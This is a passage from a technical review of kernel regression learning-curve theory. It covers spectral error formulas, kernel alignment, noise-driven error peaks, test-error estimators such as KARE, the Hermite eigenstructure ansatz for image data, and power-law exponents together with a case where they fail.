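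This is the most precise version of the alignment claim for kernels, but its ranking of two targets can change with the number of examples. Suppose one three-bit target has half its power in the constant mode and half in parity, and another is a product of two bits. The formula gives the first target the lower error with four examples (0.90 against 0.99) and the second the lower error with seven (0.21 against 0.57), so a single alignment score could not give both rankings.

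The result also doesn't rank kernels. Canatar and colleagues warn that, for a fixed target, changing the kernel changes both the cumulative power and the eigenvalues, and comparing the errors requires both.

### What a close match means

Yang and Salman's idea that the eigenvalues should be close to the target's squared coefficients has two readings, and they have different answers.

For a fixed kernel, the test error is a weighted average over modes, so the target it learns best has all its power in the top mode. In the three-bit example, a constant target has an error of 0.06, while a target with power proportional to the eigenvalues has an error of 0.32.

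One can also fix the target and ask which kernel learns it best. If we know the target f exactly, the question is trivial, because the kernel f(x)f(x') recovers f from a single example. The question is useful when we know the target's power v_i² in each mode i but not the signs of the coefficients v_i. If every combination of signs is equally likely, the best kernel has the same modes, with eigenvalues proportional to v_i².

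Jacot and colleagues state the general version of this result. For a random target with mean zero and covariance Σ(x, x'), kernel regression does best with Σ as the kernel and the ridge δ set to the noise variance. The test error is then nκ. This choice is best because kernel regression's predictions are linear in the labels. The average squared error of any such method depends on the target only through its covariance, and this kernel and ridge give the best linear prediction.

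Yang and Salman treat the kernel as a prior, which fits this second reading. The claim that networks generalise well when most of the target's power is in the top modes is about the first reading.

### Noise and error peaks

More data can make kernel regression worse. The simplest case has N modes with equal eigenvalues, no other modes and no ridge. For n below N, every mode has learnability n/N, and E_0 is 1/(1 − n/N). With clean labels, the test error falls linearly with n and reaches zero at n = N. With noisy labels, the noise term grows without limit as n approaches N.

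If the noise variance is 10% of the target's power, for example, the error measured against the true function is 60% of that power at n = N/2, 100% at n = 0.9N and 10% at n = 2N. Near n = N, the kernel has just enough modes to fit every label, including its noise. With more examples than modes, the fit averages the noise out.

Simon and colleagues describe the peak as overconfidence, because all of the kernel's learnability goes to N modes and it must fit all the training data with them. If the eigenvalues fall gradually, some learnability goes to modes beyond the first n, so E_0 stays smaller. A ridge has a similar effect. Canatar and colleagues found that, with equal eigenvalues, the best ridge is the same for every n and removes the peak. If the eigenvalues and the target's power each add up to 1, the best δ equals the noise variance. A larger ridge slows learning more than necessary.

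Error can also rise without any noise, starting from the first example. According to Simon and colleagues, this happens for a target along mode i when

λ_i < (λ_1² + λ_2² + …) / (2(λ_1 + λ_2 + … + δ)).

In the three-bit example, the threshold is 0.34, so the first few training examples increase the error for products of two or three bits and reduce it for constants and single bits.

### Learning stages on the sphere

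The new formula also produces Sollich's staircase. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of high dimension d, Bordelon and colleagues derived the stages that Ghosh and colleagues later proved, in which the kernel learns the degree-k part of the target when n is on the order of d^k. As n grows within a stage, the error in the degree-k part eventually falls as 1/n².

Canatar and colleagues showed that each stage behaves like the simple case with equal eigenvalues, but with a different ridge and noise. Write F_k for the fractional variance of degree k and P_k for the target's power in that degree, and let the eigenvalues add up to 1. Then

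effective ridge = (δ + F_(k+1) + F_(k+2) + …) / F_k,

effective noise = (σ² + P_(k+1) + P_(k+2) + …) / P_k.

The sums over higher degrees are the ridge and the noise that unlearned modes add. Together, the two expressions determine whether a stage has its own error peak.

### What fractional variance gets right and misses

These expressions justify part of Yang and Salman's measure. In high dimensions, the kernel affects each stage only through its fractional variances and the ridge.

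But a large fractional variance in the target's degree is not enough, because the effective ridge depends on how that variance compares with the total for higher degrees. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a target of degree 2, the NTK has a larger fractional variance in that degree than the CK, but its effective ridge is also larger (0.43 compared with 0.14).

On 128 bits, with 8,128 modes of degree 2, the high-dimensional formula gives these errors for such a target, relative to the true function and as a share of its power:

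| Examples | Noise variance | CK | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,128 | none | 18% | 31% |
| 16,256 | none | 2% | 9% |
| 8,128 | half the target's power | 63% | 50% |

The CK is better with clean labels, and the NTK is better with heavy noise.

Fractional variance also does not determine how many examples are needed to learn a given degree. Bordelon and colleagues computed that, for the NTK of a 10-layer network, each degree's fractional variance stays about constant as the dimension d grows, although the number of examples needed to learn degree k grows as d^k.

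The formula also predicts that the best depth depends on n for a target that mixes degrees, such as the majority vote of three of the 128 bits. With 256 clean examples, the NTK has an error of about 43% with one hidden layer and 55% with three. With 8,128 examples, the error is about 35% with one hidden layer and 27% with three. By then both kernels have learned the linear part, but the one-layer kernel has a smaller effective ridge, so it more readily fits quadratic functions to the target's cubic part, which it cannot represent. Beyond about 341,000 examples, the number of modes of degree 3, only the three-layer kernel keeps improving.

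In one respect, Yang and Salman's idea of a match does better than its first test suggested. Canatar and colleagues found that the error at every stage is lowest when the effective ridge equals the effective noise. Without noise or a ridge, a kernel satisfies this at every stage if its fractional variance in each degree equals the target's share of power in that degree. The match has to cover all the degrees, but it can be made even for a single fixed target, because in this limit the error does not depend on how the power is divided among modes of the same degree.

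### Tests with trained networks

The formula describes kernel regression, so it applies to a network only if the network behaves like its kernel. Bordelon and colleagues tested this with single-degree targets. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden units on 30-dimensional inputs, and four-layer networks with 500 units per hidden layer. The networks' errors closely matched the theory. The four-layer networks began to learn the degree-2 target only after about 200 examples and did not learn the degree-4 target in the range tested. The theory also matched the total error when the target was another randomly initialised network, which has power in many degrees.

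Canatar and colleagues trained a wider two-layer network, with 50,000 hidden units, on a linear target in 25 dimensions with several levels of label noise. The error of kernel regression with the NTK matched the predicted curves very closely. The trained network's error matched them up to a certain number of examples, then deviated.

They attribute this to the network's finite width and say that with so many examples it is underparameterised (it has too few weights for the data). The claim that it is underparameterised is hard to accept as stated, since a network of this size has about 1.3 million weights. The fixed-kernel approximation probably breaks down well before the network becomes underparameterised. Lee and colleagues had already found that the gap between a network and its linear version grows with dataset size.

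Simon and colleagues varied the width of networks with four hidden layers, trained on 8-bit inputs. Their predictions remained informative down to a width of about 50, and the networks learned lower-degree functions better at every width. However, they used small learning rates, and they report that results with larger ones matched the theory less well.

These experiments are good evidence that the formula predicts learning curves for wide networks trained on artificial data in a way that keeps the kernel nearly fixed. They are much weaker evidence for networks trained in the usual way, where the kernel can change.

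### How training time and sample size combine

The same formula helps explain the deep bootstrap effect, which Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2020. They found that after a fixed number of training steps, a network's test error depended little on the size of its training set, unless the set was so small that the network had already fitted it. More data helped mainly by letting the network keep improving for longer.

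Simon and colleagues model this with kernel ridge regression, using the ridge in place of early stopping. Ali and colleagues had already proved that the two generalise very similarly. The ridge δ corresponds to an effective training time τ = n/δ, so a smaller ridge means longer training.

The equation for κ implies that κ can never be lower than δ/n, which is 1/τ. It also can't be lower than κ_0, the value it would have with the same n and no ridge. For the power-law spectra common in real data, κ is close to whichever of these limits is higher, which gives two regimes:

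- Early in training, when τ is much smaller than 1/κ_0, κ is about 1/τ. The training time determines which modes the kernel has learned, so adding examples changes almost nothing. Training error and test error are nearly equal.
- Late in training, when τ is much larger than 1/κ_0, κ is about κ_0. The number of examples determines which modes the kernel has learned, and further training reduces the training error but not the test error.

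The change between them is gradual. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i², κ is about 2.6 times κ_0 when τ = 1/κ_0, and it is still 19% above κ_0 after ten times as much training. This account extends Ghosh and colleagues' theorem about data on a sphere to other kernels and data, but less rigorously.

To test this prediction, Simon and colleagues ran kernel regression on MNIST digits split into two classes. The error curves for different n overlapped at first and then separated at about the predicted times. They also repeated Nakkiran and colleagues' experiment with a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and found curves with the same shape.

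The kernel experiment tests the prediction directly, but the comparison with the ResNet is only qualitative. The ResNet experiment used a different dataset and loss function, and nobody used the ResNet's own kernel to predict when its curves should separate. The resemblance shows that kernel regression can reproduce the effect, but the ResNet may produce it for other reasons.

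## Predicting learning curves on real data (2020–2026)

The error formula requires all of the kernel's eigenvalues and all of the target's coefficients. These are easy to calculate when the inputs are random bits and the target is a polynomial of known degree. For photographs, the input distribution is unknown, so the eigenvalues are too. The coefficients are a bigger obstacle, because they describe the function that training is supposed to find. For this reason, *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) calls the formula's result the "omniscient risk estimate".

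One way around this is to calculate the eigenvalues and coefficients from a large labelled dataset, then compare the errors the formula gives with those measured on the same dataset. If the two agree, the formula can explain why one task is harder than another. But it does so only after the fact, because the calculation uses the labels of the test images, and a prediction has to be made without them.

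### Explaining errors with the full dataset

Canatar and colleagues took the first approach. They computed the table of similarities between all the images in a dataset, both training and test, and treated these images as the entire population. To get the target's coefficients, they combined the table's eigenvectors with the labels. They then trained on random subsets of various sizes and compared the measured errors with the formula's predictions.

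Their first test used the NTK of a two-layer network on two tasks from MNIST: telling 0s from 1s, and telling 8s from 9s. The formula closely matched the measured errors on both tasks. The error fell faster for 0s and 1s because their labels have more of their power in the first few modes, as the cumulative power curves show. The eigenvalues were too similar across the two pairs of digits to account for the difference.

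Canatar and colleagues call this explanation heuristic because their ranking result compares two targets on the same inputs, and here the images differ. The difference in images matters little in practice, because the inputs affect the formula only through the eigenvalues and the target power. The ranking therefore also applies to different inputs if the eigenvalues are nearly equal.

A second test used a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity score falls off with the squared distance between two images, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two datasets again had similar eigenvalues but very different cumulative power, and the formula again matched the measured errors. With noise of variance 0.5 added to the labels, the error rose to a peak and then fell as n grew. The peak came entirely from variation in the learned function between training sets, while the average learned function kept getting closer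 to the target.

These tests are good evidence that alignment explains why some real tasks are harder than others, because the eigenvalues, the other possible cause, barely changed. They do not show that anyone could have predicted the errors in advance.

### Estimating test error from the training set

Jacot and colleagues named their 2020 paper after an estimate that needs only the training set, the kernel alignment risk estimator (KARE). It starts from the training error of kernel ridge regression, which is

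(δ²/n) × yᵀ(K_n + δI)⁻²y.

The theory behind the error formula implies that the test error is about (nκ/δ)² times the training error, whatever the target. Calculating κ normally requires the eigenvalues, but Jacot and colleagues proved that 1/κ is close to the trace of (K_n + δI)⁻¹, which depends only on the training inputs. Substituting this gives

KARE = n yᵀ(K_n + δI)⁻²y / (trace of (K_n + δI)⁻¹)².

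The δ² in the training error cancels, so KARE can be informative even when δ is zero and the training error is zero too.

In the four-input kernel used earlier to illustrate kernel-target alignment, the first two inputs have a similarity of 0.5, as do the last two, and no other inputs are similar. With δ = 0, the training error is zero for any labels, but KARE is 0.25 for the labels +1, +1, −1, −1 and 2.25 for the labels +1, −1, +1, −1.

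Leaving out each input in turn and predicting its label from the other three gives the same two numbers. Each prediction is half the label of the one similar input. When the left-out label is 1, the prediction is 0.5 with the first set of labels, for a squared error of 0.25, and −0.5 with the second set, for a squared error of 2.25.

In general, the error on a left-out data point i is the ith entry of (K_n + δI)⁻¹y divided by the ith diagonal entry of (K_n + δI)⁻¹. KARE replaces these diagonal entries with their average. In the example they are all equal, so averaging them changes nothing.

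Craven and Wahba had proposed the same estimate in 1978 under the name generalised cross-validation. Wei and colleagues write it as the training error divided by the square of an average, taken over the eigenvalues of K_n, of

δ / (δ + eigenvalue).

This average is δ/n times the trace in KARE, so the two estimates are algebraically identical.

KARE still depends on the task when δ goes to zero. In the four-input example, the two sets of labels give very different values at δ = 0. Canatar and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they state that KARE no longer depends on the kernel or the task in this limit. However, Jacot and colleagues' proof does fail there.

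Jacot and colleagues tested KARE on 2,000 MNIST images of 7s and 9s and on 1,000 examples from Higgs, a particle physics dataset. They tried three types of kernel with various widths and ridges, and measured the test error on 1,000 other examples. KARE was close to the test error throughout. With only 200 MNIST images, both KARE and ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a quarter of the data, found the kernel width and ridge with the lowest test error. A standard alternative based on the likelihood of the labels gave ridges that were too large.

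### Kernels taken from real networks

Wei and colleagues tested generalised cross-validation on much larger problems. They used the NTKs of actual ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, some pretrained on other data, and five image datasets, including CIFAR-100.

For networks pretrained on ImageNet, kernel regression was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning the whole network on the new task. On CIFAR-100, its classification error was 19.0%, compared with 15.9% for fine-tuning and 33.9% for a linear model on the last layer's features. On three other datasets, it was 1.4 to 6.0 percentage points worse than fine-tuning. The kernels of pretrained networks are therefore more relevant to practice than those of infinitely wide, untrained networks.

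Generalised cross-validation accurately estimated test error for both pretrained and randomly initialised networks, over a wide range of dataset sizes and ridge penalties. Wei and colleagues also proved that the estimate converges to the true test error under a condition from random matrix theory that allows the data to vary much more in some directions than in others.

Older measures did much worse. For a randomly initialised ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, Wei and colleagues tracked the quantity

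√(yᵀK_n⁻¹y / n),

which is the test error bound of Arora and colleagues without its factor of √2. It increased with n while the measured test error fell. The bound therefore gets the effect of more data backwards. Wei and colleagues conclude that the target effectively has an infinite complexity penalty under these kernels.

An accurate estimate from generalised cross-validation supports the theory of kernel regression but provides little evidence about alignment, because computing it doesn't require knowing any modes. Wei and colleagues provide separate evidence on alignment by comparing pretrained networks with randomly initialised ones. The pretrained kernels' eigenvalues decayed less favourably, but these kernels generalised better because their modes matched the targets better. Predictions based only on eigenvalues would have ranked the two kinds of network in the wrong order.

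KARE and generalised cross-validation predict a kernel's test error for the training set used, but they do not predict what that error would be with ten times as much data.

### Is training error informative?

In *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) object to predicting test error from training error. Their reason is that if the kernel matrix K_n has no zero eigenvalues, a small enough ridge makes the training error arbitrarily small for any labels. They illustrate this with four kernels on 1,000 MNIST images of 4s and 9s.

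| Kernel | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| x·x' | 0.08 | 0.382 |
| x·x'/28 | 0.106 | 0.279 |
| (x·x')²/28 | 0.0000046 | 0.193 |
| Each image similar only to itself | 0.00000004 | 1.99 |

Training error alone is a poor guide here, since the kernels with the two lowest training errors have the best and the worst test errors. KARE uses more than training error. For the last kernel in the table, K_n is a multiple of the identity matrix, so KARE equals the average squared label whatever the ridge. For labels of +1 and −1, that average is 1, the same as the error from predicting zero everywhere, so KARE would correctly indicate that this kernel is useless.

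(The test error of 1.99 is itself odd. A kernel that finds no similarity between different images predicts zero for every new image, which gives an error of 1. An error of about 2 is what results from giving each test image the label of an unrelated training image, so the calculation probably paired the two sets by position.)

The four-input example also shows that even tiny training errors can be informative. With δ = 0.1, the training error is 0.004 for the first set of labels and 0.028 for the second, which is seven times as large. Multiplying both by the same factor of about 76 gives 0.30 and 2.12, again the exact leave-one-out errors.

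Liu and colleagues also criticise KARE directly. They point out that the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages, so rescaling the average training error by a factor that varies between training sets cannot give the average test error. KARE avoids this problem by multiplying the training error by the factor separately for each training set. Liu and colleagues are right, though, that Jacot and colleagues' bounds may be too loose to guarantee anything at a given n.

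Their experiment is a more serious challenge. They took 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from Fashion-MNIST, and used each eigenvector of the kernel matrix as a target. For eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, KARE and the formula of Simon and colleagues both underestimated the error. KARE did especially badly on Fashion-MNIST.

The result for KARE is hard to interpret. These targets exist only at the 1,000 images, so the training and test images must both come from that set. If the training images are a random subset, leave-one-out cross-validation gives the right error on average for any target, apart from the effect of training on one fewer example. KARE differs from this only by averaging the diagonal entries. A consistent gap between KARE and the test error must therefore come from the averaging, which could matter if some images are much easier to predict than others, or from how Liu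 and colleagues calculated KARE. Their paper's derivation drops the square on the trace after the first line. If their code makes the same mistake, the comparison is not valid.

Even if the gap is real, it concerns targets made up entirely of modes the kernel barely learns. Real labels have much of their power in the top modes, and KARE was accurate for these labels in experiments by Jacot and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues.

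Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the alignment claim. They trained a kernel on images of 4s and 9s twice, first with a combination of the third and fifth eigenvectors as the target, and then with a combination of the 100th and 101st. The kernel fitted the training data almost perfectly both times, but did well on new images only for the first target.

### Finding the modes from the covariance of the data

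None of these methods connects a learning curve to recognisable properties of the images, because diagonalising a table of similarities gives each mode as a long list of numbers and KARE does not use modes. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes an explicit formula for the modes and eigenvalues.

Their formula covers kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, which include the CK and NTK of any fully connected network. For inputs of a fixed length r, such a kernel is a power series in the dot product:

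K(x, x') = q_0 + q_1(x·x') + q_2(x·x')²/2! + q_3(x·x')³/3! + ….

The prediction uses the data's covariance, which determines the directions in which the data vary most. Let γ_i be the variance along the ith direction, and let z_i be an input's coordinate along it, scaled to have variance 1.

Karkada and colleagues propose that each mode is a product of Hermite polynomials, one for each direction. The first four of these polynomials are 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and (z³ − 3z)/√6. If a mode has degree m_1 in the first direction, m_2 in the second and so on, with a total degree of k, its eigenvalue is

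λ = q_k × γ_1^(m_1) × γ_2^(m_2) × ….

They call this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess that is then checked). If the data vary equally in all d directions, every γ_i is r²/d and the formula reduces to Φ^(k)(0)/d^k, the high-dimensional limit that Yang and Salman found.

The reasoning behind the ansatz is easiest to follow with one-dimensional data and a Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x')²/(2w²)) whose width w is large compared with the spread of the data. The kernel is then close to a sum of terms proportional to (xx')^k/w^(2k), each much smaller than the one before. The constant term dominates, so the top mode is nearly constant. The next mode is proportional to x, and the third involves x². The product of any two different modes must average to zero over the data, so we subtract the average of x² from x², which gives the second-degree Hermite polynomial. Higher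 powers give the remaining modes in the same way.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the data are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second, and the kernel is Gaussian with w² = 10. For this kernel, q_k is exp(−r²/w²)/w^(2k), where r² is the sum of the variances, here 1.05. So q_0 is 0.900, and q_k falls by a factor of 10 with each further degree. The exact eigenvalues are known for a Gaussian kernel on Gaussian data, so we can check the ansatz against them.

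| Mode | Degree | Eigenvalue from the ansatz | Exact eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.912 |
| z_1 | 1 | 0.0900 | 0.0765 |
| (z_1² − 1)/√2 | 2 | 0.0090 | 0.0064 |
| z_2 | 1 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| (z_1³ − 3z_1)/√6 | 3 | 0.00090 | 0.00054 |
| z_1z_2 | 2 | 0.00045 | 0.00038 |

The ansatz orders the modes correctly but overestimates the eigenvalues of higher powers of z_1. A wider kernel would reduce these errors.

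The kernel learns these functions in a different order than it would if the data varied equally in all directions. The quadratic function of z_1 has a larger eigenvalue than the linear function z_2, so the kernel learns it from fewer examples. Degree alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a function is to learn. A quadratic function along a direction in which images vary a lot can be easier to learn than a linear function along a direction in which they vary little.

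### What Karkada and colleagues proved

They proved two theorems for normally distributed data. In the first, the modes and eigenvalues of a Gaussian kernel converge to those of the ansatz as the kernel's width increases. The second covers kernels that are a power series in the dot product, where each q_(k+1) is at most a small fraction ε of q_k. The error of the ansatz then shrinks in proportion to ε as ε goes to zero.

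The theorems are not trivial even though the kernel becomes almost constant in both limits, because the ansatz also gives the correct relative sizes of the small eigenvalues. These determine which functions the kernel learns once it has learned the constant function. The theorems do not cover the NTK of a ReLU network, where the evidence for the ansatz is experimental.

### Learning curves for images

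Karkada and colleagues first compared the ansatz with the measured eigenvalues and eigenvectors of several kernels on three image datasets: CIFAR-5m (over five million generated images similar to CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors matched well. The researchers then put the predicted eigenvalues into the error formula.

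For artificial targets that are known Hermite polynomials, this is a real prediction, because the calculation needs only the covariance of the images and the coefficients q_k, and no labels. On ImageNet, it accurately predicted how many examples various polynomials need for the error to fall to half the target's power, including the constant factors that theories of rates leave out.

Learning curves are harder to predict for real labels because one has to measure the target's coefficients. Karkada and colleagues used 80,000 labelled images to estimate the coefficients of 30,000 Hermite polynomials. Ordinary linear regression gave poor estimates. Fitting the polynomials one at a time worked on artificial Gaussian data. Image data are not quite Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly, and this method counted some of the target's power twice. They fixed this by removing from each polynomial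 its overlap with the earlier ones. They treated any remaining power as noise.

With these coefficients, the formula accurately predicted learning curves for tasks such as separating vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m, or even digits from odd digits in SVHN. The tests with real labels used Laplace kernels, whose similarity score has a sharp peak where two inputs coincide, and Gaussian kernels. The NTK learning curves used artificial targets, so they are less direct evidence about neural networks on real tasks.

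The need for 80,000 labels also limits what the method can predict. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that finding all the coefficients from N examples is as hard as learning the target, and they aim only to predict errors for training sets of up to N examples. Someone with 80,000 labelled images therefore cannot use the method to predict how much a million would help. But the coefficients do not depend on the kernel, so one set of measurements is enough to predict learning curves for many kernels without training any of them.

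They also compared their method with two alternatives on the same task. Diagonalising a table of 25,000 images gave good predictions for small n but worse ones as n approached 25,000, because a finite table distorts the modes with small eigenvalues. The same distortion may have affected Liu and colleagues' test of the formula, which took both the modes and the training sets from the same 1,000 images. The second alternative, assuming that the data vary equally in every direction, gave clearly wrong predictions. Yang and Salman's spectra are therefore not a good substitute for the spectrum of a kernel on photographs.

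### Where the ansatz breaks down

The first condition is that the kernel is wide compared with the data or, more generally, that q_k is much larger than γ_1q_(k+1). If the Gaussian kernel in the two-dimensional example had a width of 1 instead of √10, the ansatz would give every power of z_1 the same eigenvalue, but the exact eigenvalues would fall by a factor of about 0.38 with each degree. Karkada and colleagues saw this failure in simulations when they reduced the width to about 1.

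The second condition applies to kernels with a sharp point where two inputs coincide, such as the Laplace kernel and the NTK of a ReLU network. The ansatz uses only the kernel's values on a sphere, so the inputs must all have nearly the same length. This happens when the data vary substantially in many directions, which Karkada and colleagues measure by the effective dimension,

(γ_1 + γ_2 + …)² / (γ_1² + γ_2² + …).

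They found that an effective dimension of about 20 is usually enough for the Laplace kernel, but unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have an effective dimension of only about 9. For the Laplace kernel and the NTK, they therefore made the variances in different directions more equal and scaled every image to the same length. Without the scaling, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real labels failed, so the good results for these kernels apply to processed images.

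Another problem with these kernels is that their coefficients q_k grow so quickly that the predicted eigenvalues eventually rise with degree, without limit. Karkada and colleagues get good results by stopping at a degree between 5 and 10, but adding more terms would eventually make the approximation worse.

Finally, the data must be close enough to normally distributed. Karkada and colleagues have no precise test for this, but they compared four datasets by plotting the distribution of the first few coordinates z_i. CIFAR-10 looked fairly close to normal, SVHN less so, MNIST even less, and a table of mushroom characteristics not at all. The ansatz became less accurate in the same order, although it still predicted the trend of the eigenvalues roughly correctly even for the mushroom data. So the theory works better on complex photographs than on MNIST, which researchers usually choose for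 its simplicity.

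## Power-law spectra, and where the predicted exponent fails (2019–2026)

Predicting a whole learning curve takes thousands of eigenvalues and coefficients, but two exponents can be enough to predict how fast the error falls. On some real datasets, the eigenvalues λ_i fall roughly as i^(−b) and the target power v_i² falls roughly as i^(−a). The error formula then implies that the error falls as a power of n. One can compare the predicted power with experiments, but it is provably wrong in at least one simple case.

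### From two exponents to a learning curve

Suppose the labels are clean and the ridge is zero. In the equation for κ, modes with eigenvalues well above κ each add about 1 to the total, and modes well below κ add little. The total has to be n, so about n modes have eigenvalues above κ, which makes κ comparable to λ_n, or n^(−b). The kernel therefore learns roughly the first n modes, and the error is roughly the target power in the others:

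v_(n+1)² + v_(n+2)² + … ≈ n^(−(a−1)) / (a − 1).

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart found this exponent in 2019 for training points on a regular grid, and Bordelon and colleagues derived it from the error formula.

For example, when a = b = 2, the simple sum of the power beyond mode n is about 1/n. The full formula gives κ = (π/2n)², an overfitting coefficient of 2 and a test error of π²/(4n), or about 2.5/n. The simple sum is too low by a factor of about 2.5 but has the right exponent, so ten times as many examples reduce the error tenfold.

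The prediction requires that 2b > a − 1, because kernel regression never fully learns even the top modes. When λ_i is well above κ, the missing fraction 1 − L_i is about κ/λ_i, so the squared error left in that mode falls as κ², or n^(−2b). This error is usually negligible, but if b = 2 and a = 6, it falls as n^(−4) while the power beyond mode n falls faster, as n^(−5), so the total error falls as n^(−4).

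When the condition holds, b has no effect on the exponent. Two kernels with the same modes in the same order learn at the same rate, and differences in their eigenvalues change only the constant in front of the power law.

### How noise changes the exponent

With noisy labels, a learner should fit fewer than n modes from n examples. If it estimates the first k coefficients and ignores the rest, it misses about k^(−(a−1)) of the power, and noise adds an error of about σ²/n to each estimated coefficient, or kσ²/n in total. These two errors balance when k grows as n^(1/a), and the total error then falls as n^(−(a−1)/a). This is the classical rate that Caponnetto and De Vito proved for ridge regression with a tuned penalty.

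For a = 2, the exponent is therefore 1 with clean labels and ½ with noisy ones. Papers before 2021 had reported exponents of both kinds. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, showed that noise accounts for the difference. An earlier explanation was that some papers described typical targets and others the worst case. They also found that even with noisy labels, the error first falls at the clean rate and slows later. For a = 2 and the best ridge, it slows at around n = 1/σ². If there is little noise, a real dataset may be too small to show the slower rate.

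Without a ridge, the error eventually levels off, at a value the formula gives as (b − 1)σ² above the noise in the test labels. With a = b = 2 and σ² = 0.01, noise becomes the larger part of the error once n passes about 250.

Cui and colleagues tested the exponents on three datasets, to which they added noise: odd against even MNIST digits, T-shirts against coats in Fashion-MNIST, and the critical temperatures of superconductors. They estimated a and b from the kernel matrix and the labels, without fitting any learning curve. In the notation used here, their estimates give:

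| Dataset and kernel | b | Clean exponent, a − 1 | Noisy exponent, (a − 1)/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, polynomial | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST, polynomial | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Superconductors, Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The measured curves agreed well with these slopes, though the estimates depend somewhat on how one fits the power laws. For the superconductors, the two exponents are too close to tell apart. All the exponents are small, so halving the error takes about seven times as many examples at an exponent of 0.36 and about fourteen times as many at 0.26.

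### Alignment without power laws

Balancing missing power against noise also works for spectra that follow no power law. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this balance to define a measure of alignment called the effective span dimension. It is the smallest k for which the target power beyond the first k modes is at most kσ²/n.

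For v_i² = 1/i², σ² = 0.25 and 10,000 examples, the effective span dimension is 200. Keeping only the best number of top modes gives an error of about 0.01, whereas the formula for kernel regression with b = 2 and no ridge gives about 0.25.

Huang and colleagues prove that the best error any method can guarantee for all targets with effective span dimension at most K is Kσ²/n, up to constant factors. For power laws, this reproduces the classical noisy rate.

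The effective span dimension depends on the eigenvalues only through their order. Two kernels with the same list of eigenvalues, but with those eigenvalues belonging to different modes, can have very different effective span dimensions for the same target. Older measures that use only the eigenvalues cannot distinguish such kernels. The theorem therefore strongly supports the idea that alignment determines how hard a target is to learn from noisy data.

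It is less useful as a forecast, because computing the dimension requires the target's coefficients and the guarantee concerns the worst target in a class. The main proofs also use a simplified model, in which one observes each coefficient directly with independent noise. Huang and colleagues extend them to kernel regression, where the finite sample adds an error that they can control for bounded targets. The theorem gives no useful rate for clean labels, the case where the predicted exponent can fail.

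### A classification task with a gap between the classes

The predictions for clean labels had worked well on images, although images do not satisfy the assumptions behind these predictions. In *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022) studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a single number x, and the target is the sign of x, so the boundary between the two classes is at zero. Near the boundary, the density of the data is proportional to |x|^χ. It is roughly constant there when χ = 0, while examples become rare near the boundary when χ > 0, as one might expect between two classes of images. They use the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x'|/w), with clean labels and no ridge.

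The true exponent follows from the two training points closest to the boundary, x_A on the left and x_B on the right. On average about one of the n points lies between 0 and the typical position of x_B, so

1/n ≈ ∫ x^χ dx from 0 to x_B, which is proportional to x_B^(χ+1).

The distance from the boundary to the nearest point therefore shrinks as n^(−1/(χ+1)). For χ = 1 this is n^(−1/2), much slower than the n^(−1) rate for data of constant density.

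When w is large, kernel regression with this kernel connects neighbouring training points with straight lines. The prediction is correct to the right of x_B, where all the labels are +1, and to the left of x_A, where they are all −1. Between x_A and x_B, the prediction is a sloping line from −1 to +1, while the target jumps at zero. The squared error there is of order one, so the test error is proportional to the probability that a new input lands there. That probability is about 2/n on average, whatever χ is, so the test error falls as n^(−1). Tomasini and colleagues prove that this also holds for a kernel of any fixed width.

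To get the spectral prediction, they needed the modes. Following an idea of Basri and colleagues, they differentiated the eigenfunction equation twice and obtained

φ''(x) = (1/w² − 2p(x)/(λw)) φ(x),

where p is the density of the data. This has the same form as Schrödinger's equation in quantum mechanics, and physicists have good approximate solutions for it. The eigenvalues fall as i^(−2), so b = 2. The target has no power in the symmetric modes, and in the antisymmetric ones its power falls with exponent

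a = (3χ + 4)/(χ + 2).

For χ = 0 this gives a − 1 = 1, which is correct. For χ = 1 it gives a = 7/3, so the predicted error falls as n^(−4/3). The condition 2b > a − 1 holds easily, so the simple sum has the same exponent as the full formula. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples should then reduce the error by a factor of about 464, but the true factor is 100.

### Why the formula fails

In the formula, the effective regularisation κ smooths the learned function near the boundary. Tomasini and colleagues show that for a large dataset, a ridge δ spreads the jump over a width of about (δ/n)^(1/(2+χ)). Without a ridge, κ, which is about n^(−2), replaces δ/n, so for χ = 1 the formula gives a jump about n^(−2/3) wide. But the training points nearest the boundary are about n^(−1/2) away from it. Leaving out constants, with 10,000 examples the formula gives a width of 0.002, but there are typically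 no data within 0.01 of the boundary, so the data can't locate the jump that precisely.

The formula also assumes that the error is nearly the same for every large training set. This is reasonable when many examples each contribute a little, but here the error depends on two points. For χ = 1 and a wide kernel, if both points are at distance x from the boundary, the error is about x²/6, so doubling the distance quadruples the error. More data bring the points closer to the boundary, but the relative variation in error between training sets stays the same.

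The modes violate the Gaussian assumption. Near the boundary their amplitude grows as |x|^(−χ/4), so they all take large values in the same rare places, which independent normal draws would not do.

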